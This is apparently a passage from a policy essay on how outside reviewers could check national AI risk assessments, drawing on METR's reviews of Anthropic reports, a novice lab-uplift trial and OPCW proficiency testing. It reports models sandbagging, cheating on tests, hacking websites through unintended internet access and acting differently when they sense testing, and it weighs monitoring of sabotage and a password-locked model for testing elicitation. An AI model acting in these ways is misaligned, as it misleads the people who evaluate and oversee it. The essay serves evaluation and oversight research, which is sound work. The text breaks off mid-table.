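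Poor elicitation is harder to detect, but a summary sometimes contains enough information for readers to question whether the testing was adequate. In September 2026, outside readers reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the very scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. The readers thought this was probably right, but most of the case depended on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in total and only three for the feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three experts in a sample see no danger, up to 63% of similar experts could disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

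The readers also questioned the computing budget for one automated test, in which the model had to design RNA sequences. The model could use a million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50. Human specialists could spend two or three hours on the task, which would cost $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour that the readers assumed. Allowing for the model's other resources, the readers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources the model had.

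They could not tell whether more computing would have raised the model's score, so they asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with the amount used. A panel with only a summary would often be able to raise a question like this but not answer it. It could still refuse to accept the result until it got an answer.

Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its chemical and biological findings for this model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, so such a check is possible.

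Summaries of many tests give reviewers too little detail even to raise a question. When Ho and Berg examined company reports from mid-2025, benchmarks were the only biological tests whose results they could clearly interpret, because they could usually look at example questions.

Reviewers can learn more from a summary by comparing it with the previous one, as climate reviewers do when a country recalculates its emissions. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says that its models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls substitution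 for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. Someone who read only the August report might not realise that the threshold had become harder to meet.

### A missing answer behind "none"

In the clearest case of reviewers finding something in unpublished evidence, they found a counting error. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests for this had become too easy for the model, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

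METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 employees had first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

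Anthropic disclosed in its public documents that five people had initially answered differently, which could have made any reader suspicious. Only METR's correspondence with Anthropic revealed the missing answer. METR also used the questionnaire, which Anthropic had shared privately, to show that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have picked that answer while believing that the chance was 40%. The question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards that answer.

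The miscount hardly mattered, because even 16 clean answers to that question would have been weak evidence. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. A panel that ran no tests would have had less other evidence to rely on, and might only have been able to conclude that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low.

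METR received only summaries of Anthropic's exchanges with the five employees, so it could not fully check whether anyone had felt pressure to change an answer. It did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it acknowledged that it lacks expertise in those fields. A panel on weapons risks would need that expertise, since the equivalent errors might be in the choice of a cell line or a reagent.

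METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was more favorable to Anthropic. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the evidence reasonably complete and agreed that the risk of sabotage by the models was low. But it disagreed with part of the reasoning and thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

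METR also said at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. In all these reviews, the company had invited scrutiny and mostly cooperated. The reviews are evidence that reviewers can find honest mistakes, but only weak evidence that they could catch a government hiding something.

### How much effort it takes

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after hearing its comments.

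METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took much more work. It required the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to nearly 140 working days, close to the 150 that Pulles estimated for an in-country review of a greenhouse gas inventory. METR drew on the same access when it judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who had only the public version of the August report would have had much less evidence.

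Even this study did not cover everything METR had planned. METR was going to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A panel in this situation should at least report which questions it had to abandon.

A standard list of questions takes much less work. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made the evaluators more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. The evaluators also had an AI review the model's written reasoning, which helped them determine that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of the model cheating.

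A panel could use both methods. It could ask every government the same questions, such as whether testers saw the model's full reasoning and whether anyone had trained the model on the test questions. An AI model could then search thousands of transcripts, which a dozen scientists would not have time to read. An official could still lie, but a false answer to a specific question is riskier for the government than a vague report, because a single former employee could expose the lie.

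### The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

The records can also matter for much larger questions than whether an answer was miscounted. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do hazardous kinds of laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

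The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of the techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

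Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a virus that carries a harmless fluorescent protein. Staff gave them safety training and goals, but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

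Active Site took unusual care over the scoring. It registered the trial in advance and finalized its analysis before learning which participants had used AI. Two couriers shuffled samples from both groups so that the staff assessing them could not tell which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points. But with only nine successes, the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

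Even with 153 people, the trial was too small, because the tasks were much harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is about as low as in the trial with 20 people per group.

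Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

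A reviewer who read only the published paper could find all of this and most of the reasons for caution, including those below. The participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Some may have used the models badly. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though it had no authority over the design.

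### What the transcripts and notebooks changed

The paper could not establish why so few people in the AI group had succeeded. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from laboratory work and cannot easily pick up from text, or the models may have given them bad advice. The difference matters a lot to a government, because better models will probably give better advice, while a lack of practical skill might remain a barrier for years.

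The original data on assembling DNA seemed to favour the tacit-knowledge explanation. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, which takes no hands-on skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, the researchers recorded 56 as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so most people appeared to have got the plan right and then failed in the practical work.

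In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so they looked at which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. The combination was wrong in 27 cases, including the four that the original researchers had recorded as failures. Another four people had the right pieces but used the wrong method to join them.

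Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable plan. Excluding those 31 leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, which is 41% instead of 21%.

In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

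The trial's main result still stands, since 4 and 5 people completed the core tasks. Some of the 31 people with an unworkable plan might have failed at the bench anyway, and the 29 with a workable one may have been more able than the rest, so 41% could be too high an estimate for novices in general. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. But the new analysis makes it much harder to cite the trial as evidence that the need for practical skill will keep novices from succeeding.

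Suppose A had cited the trial in mid-2026 and concluded that better models would make little difference, because the obstacle was hands-on skill. A panel with only the paper could have said the evidence was thin. It would have needed the notebooks, and someone who knew which pieces of DNA fit together, to show that the explanation was probably wrong for one important task. It would also have needed to work faster than this analysis, which came out more than 14 months after the trial ended.

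The original figure of 56 accurately counted the people who had requested the correct materials, so a panel that recounted the requests would have got 56 again. Reviewers with access to records therefore need to check whether a category measures what the conclusion requires, as well as whether the count is right.

### Omissions that leave little trace

Some of the most serious problems never appear in an assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 report did not mention that people working for outside contractors could use the models with no biological filters. The report still looked thorough on biological weapons. It had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it discussed how available highly effective "universal jailbreaks" were and how Anthropic dealt with them.

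The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

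A reader of the February report had no figures to recalculate or odd results to question. The company's usual monitoring records would not have helped either, because the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging. The only evidence was in the raw conversations, which nobody had a reason to search.

Once Anthropic knew of the gap, it had a model search every message people sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and roughly 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

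That is fairly reassuring, but a panel could probe further using only the published counts. Even if 34 of the 378 safety-testing conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them slightly more than 5% of the time. This matters because, according to Anthropic, a job in safety testing was what an attacker would have wanted. Reading the other 348 conversations would not have taken long.

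Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems remained undetected. Companies and governments rarely volunteer this kind of correction, and Anthropic deserves credit for it. But outsiders learned of the gap only because the company found it and chose to tell them.

Reviewers might have found the gap if they had first made their own list of everyone who can use a model, such as customers, employees, contractors, testers and business partners, and then asked Anthropic whether the filters were on for each group and how it knew. An honest official who has to explain how they know might go and check. The panel should write such a list before it opens A's report, because a well-organised report makes it easy to overlook what is missing.

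Testers can also miss failures in records they do have. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Reviewers with the logs might have caught this earlier, but only if they had thought to search for it.

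Reviewers could also look at internal messages. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal chat, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model identified a section that was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had repeatedly failed, and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

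The model checking Anthropic's report was made by Anthropic, an objection the model raised itself. B would not accept a verdict from A's own model. But A could let a model chosen by the panel search its testers' messages for abandoned trials and complaints about methods, and show the reviewers only the passages it flagged. Governments might well refuse, but this is one of the few ways document reviewers could learn about work that A left out of its report.

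### Choosing which results to report

A government can mislead a panel without reporting any false numbers by choosing which results to submit. The earlier trial with 20 people per group has a 37% chance of detecting a tripling of the success rate. If the true effect were a tripling and A ran three such trials, the chance that at least one would find no significant uplift is about 95%. A could then submit only that trial, with complete and accurate records, and the panel would find nothing wrong except its small size.

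The choice of models can have a similar effect. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and made that argument much harder to defend. If A's assessment covers only released models, its reviewers could not know how the unreleased ones would change the results.

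Medical researchers partly solve this problem by registering a trial before it starts and stating what they will measure, so that others can notice if a result is missing. Active Site did this too. Governments could do it confidentially by giving the panel a one-line entry for every uplift trial before the first participant arrives. If A registered three trials and reported one, the panel would know to ask about the other two. A could still run an unregistered trial, but the panel could refuse to count it in A's favour.

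### How many errors do expert readers catch?

Even when a flaw is on the page, expert readers often miss it. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) deliberately put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Short training courses made little difference, and the averages for the later papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

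*Who reviews the reviewers?* (Baxt et al., 1998) describes a similar experiment at an American emergency medicine journal. The researchers invented a paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and about 200 reviewers sent in reports. Roughly two-thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the paper's conclusions. An AI panel would need to make the same judgment about a national assessment.

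A panel reviewing national AI assessments should do better than this. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, often spend only a few hours on a paper and work alone, whereas the panel would have a week, a secretariat and the right to ask questions. But the researchers had planted these errors in the text, where a good reader could find them, and weak elicitation in a national assessment may not show in the text at all.

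More reviewers would help with some errors. If each reviewer has an independent 29% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one of three reviewers will spot it about 64% of the time, and at least one of twelve about 98% of the time. But reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. If a flaw is so obscure that each reviewer has only a 5% chance of spotting it, all twelve will miss it 54% of the time. Adding one person who has run laboratory trials with novices may help more than adding five more statisticians.

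### What a pass would be worth

A numerical example makes it easier to see how missed flaws affect the panel's verdicts. Suppose the panel receives 100 national assessments, 30 of which depend on weak testing, and reviewers catch half of the weak ones but wrongly fail 10% of the sound ones. These numbers are all assumptions, and nobody has measured any of them for AI assessments.

The reviewers would fail 15 weak assessments and 7 sound ones. They would pass the other 78, but 15 of those (19%) would be weak. Without any review, B would face a 30% chance that a given assessment was weak, so a pass would reassure B somewhat but still leave it reason to worry. If the reviewers caught 90% of the weak assessments, they would pass 66, and only 3 of those (about 5%) would be weak.

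The result also depends on how common weak testing is. If 60 of the 100 assessments were weak and reviewers still caught half of those, 30 of the 66 they passed would be weak, or 45%. Given how new the field is, 60 seems plausible.

In the original example, 7 of the 22 failures, or nearly a third, would be unfair. A government whose assessment failed would naturally say that it was one of the seven, so the panel would need to give specific reasons that other experts could check.

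A panel that only reads documents probably can't reach a catch rate of 90%. Suppose that 10 of the 30 weak assessments have flaws that show in a summary, 10 have flaws that show only in the underlying records, and 10 have flaws that show in neither. Even perfect readers of summaries would catch only 10, and 20 of the 83 assessments they passed would be weak (24%). Even perfect readers of the full records would catch only 20, leaving 10 weak ones among the 73 they passed (14%). To catch some of the remaining 10, the panel would need evidence from outside A's files, such as a tip from an employee or a proficiency test, in which the organisers already know the right answer.

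## Could testing the testers replace re-running their tests?

A panel that only reads documents cannot tell what a better team would have got A's models to do, but it could find out how good A's team is. In a proficiency test, an organiser gives several laboratories the same samples, whose true values it knows, and scores their answers. Laboratories that check food, water or blood take such tests regularly, and their customers can use the scores to decide whose measurements to trust.

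### How the scoring works

The organiser prepares a large batch of material, such as soybean meal that contains a mould toxin. It checks that the toxin is evenly spread, sets an "assigned value" for the concentration and sends each laboratory a portion. The laboratories report their results by a deadline, without knowing the assigned value or one another's results. The definition in TTLABS's *Policy for Participation in External Quality Assurance Programmes* (2024) requires the criteria for judging them to be set beforehand, which prevents the organiser from changing the pass mark after seeing who did badly.

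Many organisers then calculate a z-score:

z = (reported value − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test

The standard deviation here is the spread the organiser expects among competent laboratories. By the usual convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is questionable, and anything further out is unsatisfactory. If competent laboratories' errors are normally distributed with that spread, about 5% of these laboratories will score outside ±2 by chance, and about 0.3% will score outside ±3.

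Suppose every institute in an AI test receives a reference model that the organiser knows can solve 60% of a set of tasks. The organiser sets the standard deviation at 8 points. If A's institute reports 40%, its z-score is (40 − 60) / 8 = −2.5, a questionable result. The minus sign means that A's testers found less ability than the model has.

The verdict depends heavily on the deviation the organiser sets. ProGnosis Biotech (2026), which makes kits for detecting mould toxins, lists a result of 6.70 micrograms per kilogram for soybean meal with an assigned value of 5.07. That is 32% too high, but the z-score is only 1.07 because the organiser allowed a deviation of about 30% of the assigned value. An organiser who wanted A to pass could set the deviation at 12 points instead of 8, which would give A a satisfactory z-score of −1.7.

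### How the OPCW decides which laboratories to trust

The OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, needs laboratories whose analysis other countries will believe. When its inspectors bring back samples from a suspected attack, it sends the samples only to laboratories it has designated, which earn and keep that status through proficiency tests.

The OPCW runs about two tests a year on environmental samples such as soil and water, and a separate series on biomedical samples. One experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another helps judge the answers. In the environmental round that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals and a Spanish one reviewed the results, according to the OPCW (2026). A British government scientist says in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that participants have 15 days to report their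 findings after opening the samples.

A laboratory gets an A for identifying every chemical, a B for all but one, a C for finding more than it missed and a D for finding fewer than half. It gets an F for reporting a chemical that is not there, or for missing the deadline. Answers count only if the laboratory supplies enough data to prove them. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals in the March 2026 round but got a D because it did not supply enough data for any of them.

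To hold OPCW designation, a laboratory must be accredited, have taken at least three of the last five tests, and have three A's, or two A's and a B, in its latest three. It must also normally take a test every calendar year. If its grades are worse than this, the OPCW suspends the laboratory or withdraws its designation. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended.

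The OPCW (2025) names every laboratory next to its grade. Regular participants in three recent rounds did as follows:

| Round | Participants | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| April to August 2025 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Of these 66 results, 30 (45%) were a C or worse, too poor to count towards designation. Laboratories on the March 2026 list of designated laboratories got a C or worse in 7 of their 35 results (20%), compared with 23 of 31 (74%) for the others. The comparison is partly circular, because a laboratory gets onto the list by doing well. Difficulty also varies between rounds. In an earlier round, 19 of 22 laboratories got an A, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

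Even good laboratories can miss the same chemical. In the round that ended in March 2025, 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted a report missed the same one, including designated laboratories in Belgium, Germany and Spain. In the next round, at least 11 of 16 laboratories missed a closely related chemical (OPCW, 2025). If the OPCW had treated the majority's answer as correct, it would have marked the laboratories that found these chemicals wrong. It could avoid that mistake because it knew what was in the samples.

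The system also works between rivals. Laboratories in China, Iran, Russia and the United States all got A's in the March 2026 round. Forensic Magazine reports that a Chinese military laboratory judged the answers in a round that included an American nuclear weapons laboratory. A rival's judgment is probably easier to accept when a chemical is either in the sample or not.

A new test can take a long time to build. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016 and had reached only a second trial test by March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

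### When AI institutes tested the same model

Government AI institutes have no proficiency test yet, but several have compared results on the same model. They did so through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

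In a pilot exercise in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public question sets. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one, but only 89.9% in Singapore's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answers and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. The corrected score in Singapore's test was 96.2%, so faults in the test had caused about 60% of the model's apparent mistakes there.

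The three teams deliberately wrote different prompts for a reading test. The Americans spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. If 82.7 were the assigned value and the standard deviation were set at 4 points, Britain's z-score would be −2.35. Grading an institute on an experiment with prompts would be unfair, but a gap this large between two national assessments could easily change a verdict.

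A second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether results depend on the test's language and how well AI models mark answers compared with people, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber strand in which testers varied the conditions for two unnamed models. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect on success rates. The choice of tasks mattered most, with one model solving about 68% of one set and 11% of another.

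Chance also affected the results. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task for 49% of the tasks, and the other for 57%. The estimates became steadier over the first five attempts but not much steadier after that.

One of the models used up its computing budget in 81% of its failures on the harder set, but doubling the budget barely helped. That result may not apply to newer models. The Network has since referred testers to work by AISI in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on cyber tasks.

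These exercises compared methods more than institutes. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the lead institutes ran the models in all three. No public document shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them, although the reports may have left this out. The United States did not take part in the third. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the model. A proficiency test would also need this, because translating tasks or marking answers doesn't measure an institute's skill at elicitation.

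In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its guidance on automated tests. It recommends that evaluators always mark answers in a comparable way, with the same criteria and graders. They can prompt models differently to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may understate another's ability.

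The Network also recommends dividing the tasks into three groups. Testers would explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on most of the others, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Tuning on the tasks used for the final score can make a model look more capable than it is. Testers should also keep full logs and a record of the settings they tried and rejected, since a review panel would want this kind of evidence.

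The guidance does not cover human uplift trials, safeguard tests or agent tests, so it leaves out much of what a national assessment contains. AISI says members will focus particularly on agents in their next round of work.

### A reference model for AI institutes

An organiser could turn these exercises into a proficiency test by using a recent open-weight model as the sample. Each institute would run its own identical copy of the model, because the same model can perform noticeably differently depending on which company hosts it. The tasks would be safe stand-ins, such as computer security puzzles or planning laboratory work with a harmless virus.

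The institutes would have perhaps three weeks to use practice tasks to bring out as much of the model's ability as they could. The organiser would then release 100 new tasks, and each institute would run the model on them within a day and return the transcripts. By marking all the transcripts itself, the organiser could distinguish poor elicitation from poor scoring. If A's institute reported 40% but the organiser scored the same transcripts at 58%, the institute had elicited the ability well but marked the answers badly.

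Using more tasks reduces the effect of luck on an institute's score. With a true level of 60% and a set deviation of 8 points, an institute falls below −2 if it scores less than 44%. Suppose a well-run test has a 60% chance of success on each task, independent of the others. The organiser would then wrongly flag a good institute about 3% of the time with 25 tasks, and almost never with 100. Weak institutes are harder to catch. If an institute's methods brought out only 45% on average, a single round of 100 tasks would flag it only about 38% of the time. Over three rounds, the chance of at least one flag would be about 76%, which is a good reason to judge institutes on a record of several tests, as the OPCW does.

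The organiser could also include a few tasks with no solution. An institute that reported that the model had solved one would have either marked a wrong answer as right or failed to notice that the model had cheated. This error is like reporting a chemical that isn't in the sample, and it could carry the same penalty.

A panel would then read A's national assessment knowing that A's institute had scored, say, −2.5, −2.1 and −1.8 in its latest three rounds. The panel should give little weight to a finding of "no dangerous uplift" from that institute. But it could not correct A's results by adding 20 points, because the same poor prompts might lower a model's score by 5 points on one task and 40 on another.

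A reference model would not test how well an institute runs human trials. The organiser could check part of that work by sending every institute the same 50 transcripts from an old trial and comparing how they mark them. Reviewers could be tested on an invented national assessment with planted flaws, much as medical journals have tested their reviewers with deliberately flawed papers. This would measure the share of weak assessments that reviewers catch.

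### Nobody adds a known amount of ability to a model

The OPCW knows which chemicals its samples contain because a laboratory put them there, but developers do not know exactly what their models can do, so the assigned value of 60% would itself be an estimate. If the organiser instead used the average of three institutes' scores of 40%, 44% and 48%, all three would pass even if a better team could have reached 60%. In that case, all three would have underestimated the model, just as the 16 laboratories all missed the same chemical.

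The organiser could instead give several strong teams months and a large budget before the round, and use the best score that another team could reproduce as the assigned value. That score would still be only a minimum. If an institute then scored 75%, with a z-score of nearly +2, the organiser should look for leaked tasks or cheating by the model. If it found neither, it should credit the institute with a better method and raise the assigned value.

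Testing the institutes on a hidden skill would be closer to testing a laboratory on a chemical sample. The organiser could train a model to solve certain logic puzzles only when the prompt contains a secret password, and to give plausible wrong answers otherwise. It would measure the model's score with the password, then ask the institutes to bring out the skill without it. The organiser would then know that the skill was there. But a deliberately hidden skill may be much easier or harder to bring out than one acquired in ordinary training, so a good result would show competence only at a rather artificial task.

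### Would the score reflect ordinary work?

Institutes would probably try harder in a proficiency test than in a routine assessment. The British scientist who described the 15-day limit also mentioned working weekends and long hours. The OPCW (2025) announces a tentative schedule up to two years ahead, so its laboratories can plan for the extra work, and their grades reflect what they can do at their best.

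That is still useful, since an institute that fails while trying its hardest is unlikely to do better on an ordinary day. Rounds with little or no notice would reveal more. The organiser could give A's institute two days' notice and require it to use the staff, tools and budget of its latest national assessment. A developer could also submit a reference model disguised as a new product, but testers might recognise it, and few governments would want companies to deceive their officials.

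Reviewers could also compare the logs from the proficiency test with those from the national assessment. If A's testers spent $400 of computing on each task in the proficiency test but $40 in the assessment, the panel could ask why they spent less on the assessment. The comparison would cost almost nothing, and A could not avoid it by passing the proficiency test.

Stand-in tasks raise a harder problem, because skill at eliciting answers to security puzzles may not carry over to questions about pathogens. The OPCW has a milder version of this problem. The seven chemicals in its March 2026 round were all closely related to chemical weapons, but none was a weapon itself. The OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025) reports that its experts have discussed redesigning the environmental test to reflect samples from non-routine missions, which the organisation increasingly needs to analyse.

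Institutes could check whether harmless tasks are good stand-ins for secret ones by testing the same models on both and publishing only the correlation between the two sets of scores. With ten institutes, however, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so it would take years of testing rounds to learn much.

Harmless tasks also do not trigger the refusals that testers may have to overcome when they ask about weapons. The organiser could train the reference model to refuse questions about, say, baking bread, so that institutes would have to get past its refusals to obtain a good recipe. The Network warns that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a test, and a bread-baking puzzle might look more like a test than a real attacker's request would.

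Reference models go out of date quickly. A team that excelled at prompting a chatbot in 2024 may be poor at running an agent for 15 hours, the typical length of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's simulated network. Institutes would also learn the quirks of any model the organiser used repeatedly. The organiser would need a new model and new secret tasks for each round, perhaps twice a year. It could reuse a few old tasks to check whether the institutes had improved or the test had become easier. Unlike chemical samples, copies of a model cost almost nothing to make, so most of the expense would be in writing the tasks and finding the assigned value.

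### A skilled tester can still mislead

An institute with three perfect scores could still deliberately test A's own models badly, or leave the worst result out of its report. A's government could also enter its best team in the proficiency test and give the national assessment to a weaker one. The panel could guard against this by asking for the names of everyone who did each piece of work. A good record would also make it harder for A to argue that its testers knew no better if they used only a basic chat window to test its newest model.

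Proficiency tests would probably help most when testers don't realize that their elicitation is weak. In the earlier example, perfect readers of the full records would pass 73 assessments, 10 of them weak. If the panel could use proficiency records to identify 5 of those 10 without doubting any sound assessment, it would pass 68, with about 7% weak instead of 14%. The remaining five weak assessments might include the dishonest ones.

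The OPCW has safeguards against dishonesty beyond laboratories' test results. Slides by Havva Atas on the designated laboratories show that samples get new codes before they go out, and that laboratories receive blank and control samples along with the real ones. The director-general chooses which designated laboratories do the work, and the OPCW does not publicly disclose the choice, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. A country under suspicion therefore cannot simply have its own laboratory clear it.

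In the AI case, A's institute would be assessing A's models. Under the closest equivalent to the OPCW's system, the panel would choose two institutes from other countries, both with good test records, to test the models on A's premises. But A would then have to give foreign testers the access that it refused B.

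## Who would appoint the reviewers, and how would the panel be balanced?

Whether B accepts a verdict on A's report will depend partly on who chose the reviewers. B will suspect a friendly panel if A chose them, and A will be reluctant to show anything sensitive to reviewers B chose. Three international expert panels already work on AI, with very different rules for picking members. They advise an official or summarise research and don't grade states' assessments, so they rarely have to say that a particular government did poor work.

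The Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, follows the *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (OPCW, 2011). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

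| | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise the Director-General on science relevant to the chemical weapons treaty | Summarise research on what advanced AI can do and its risks | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
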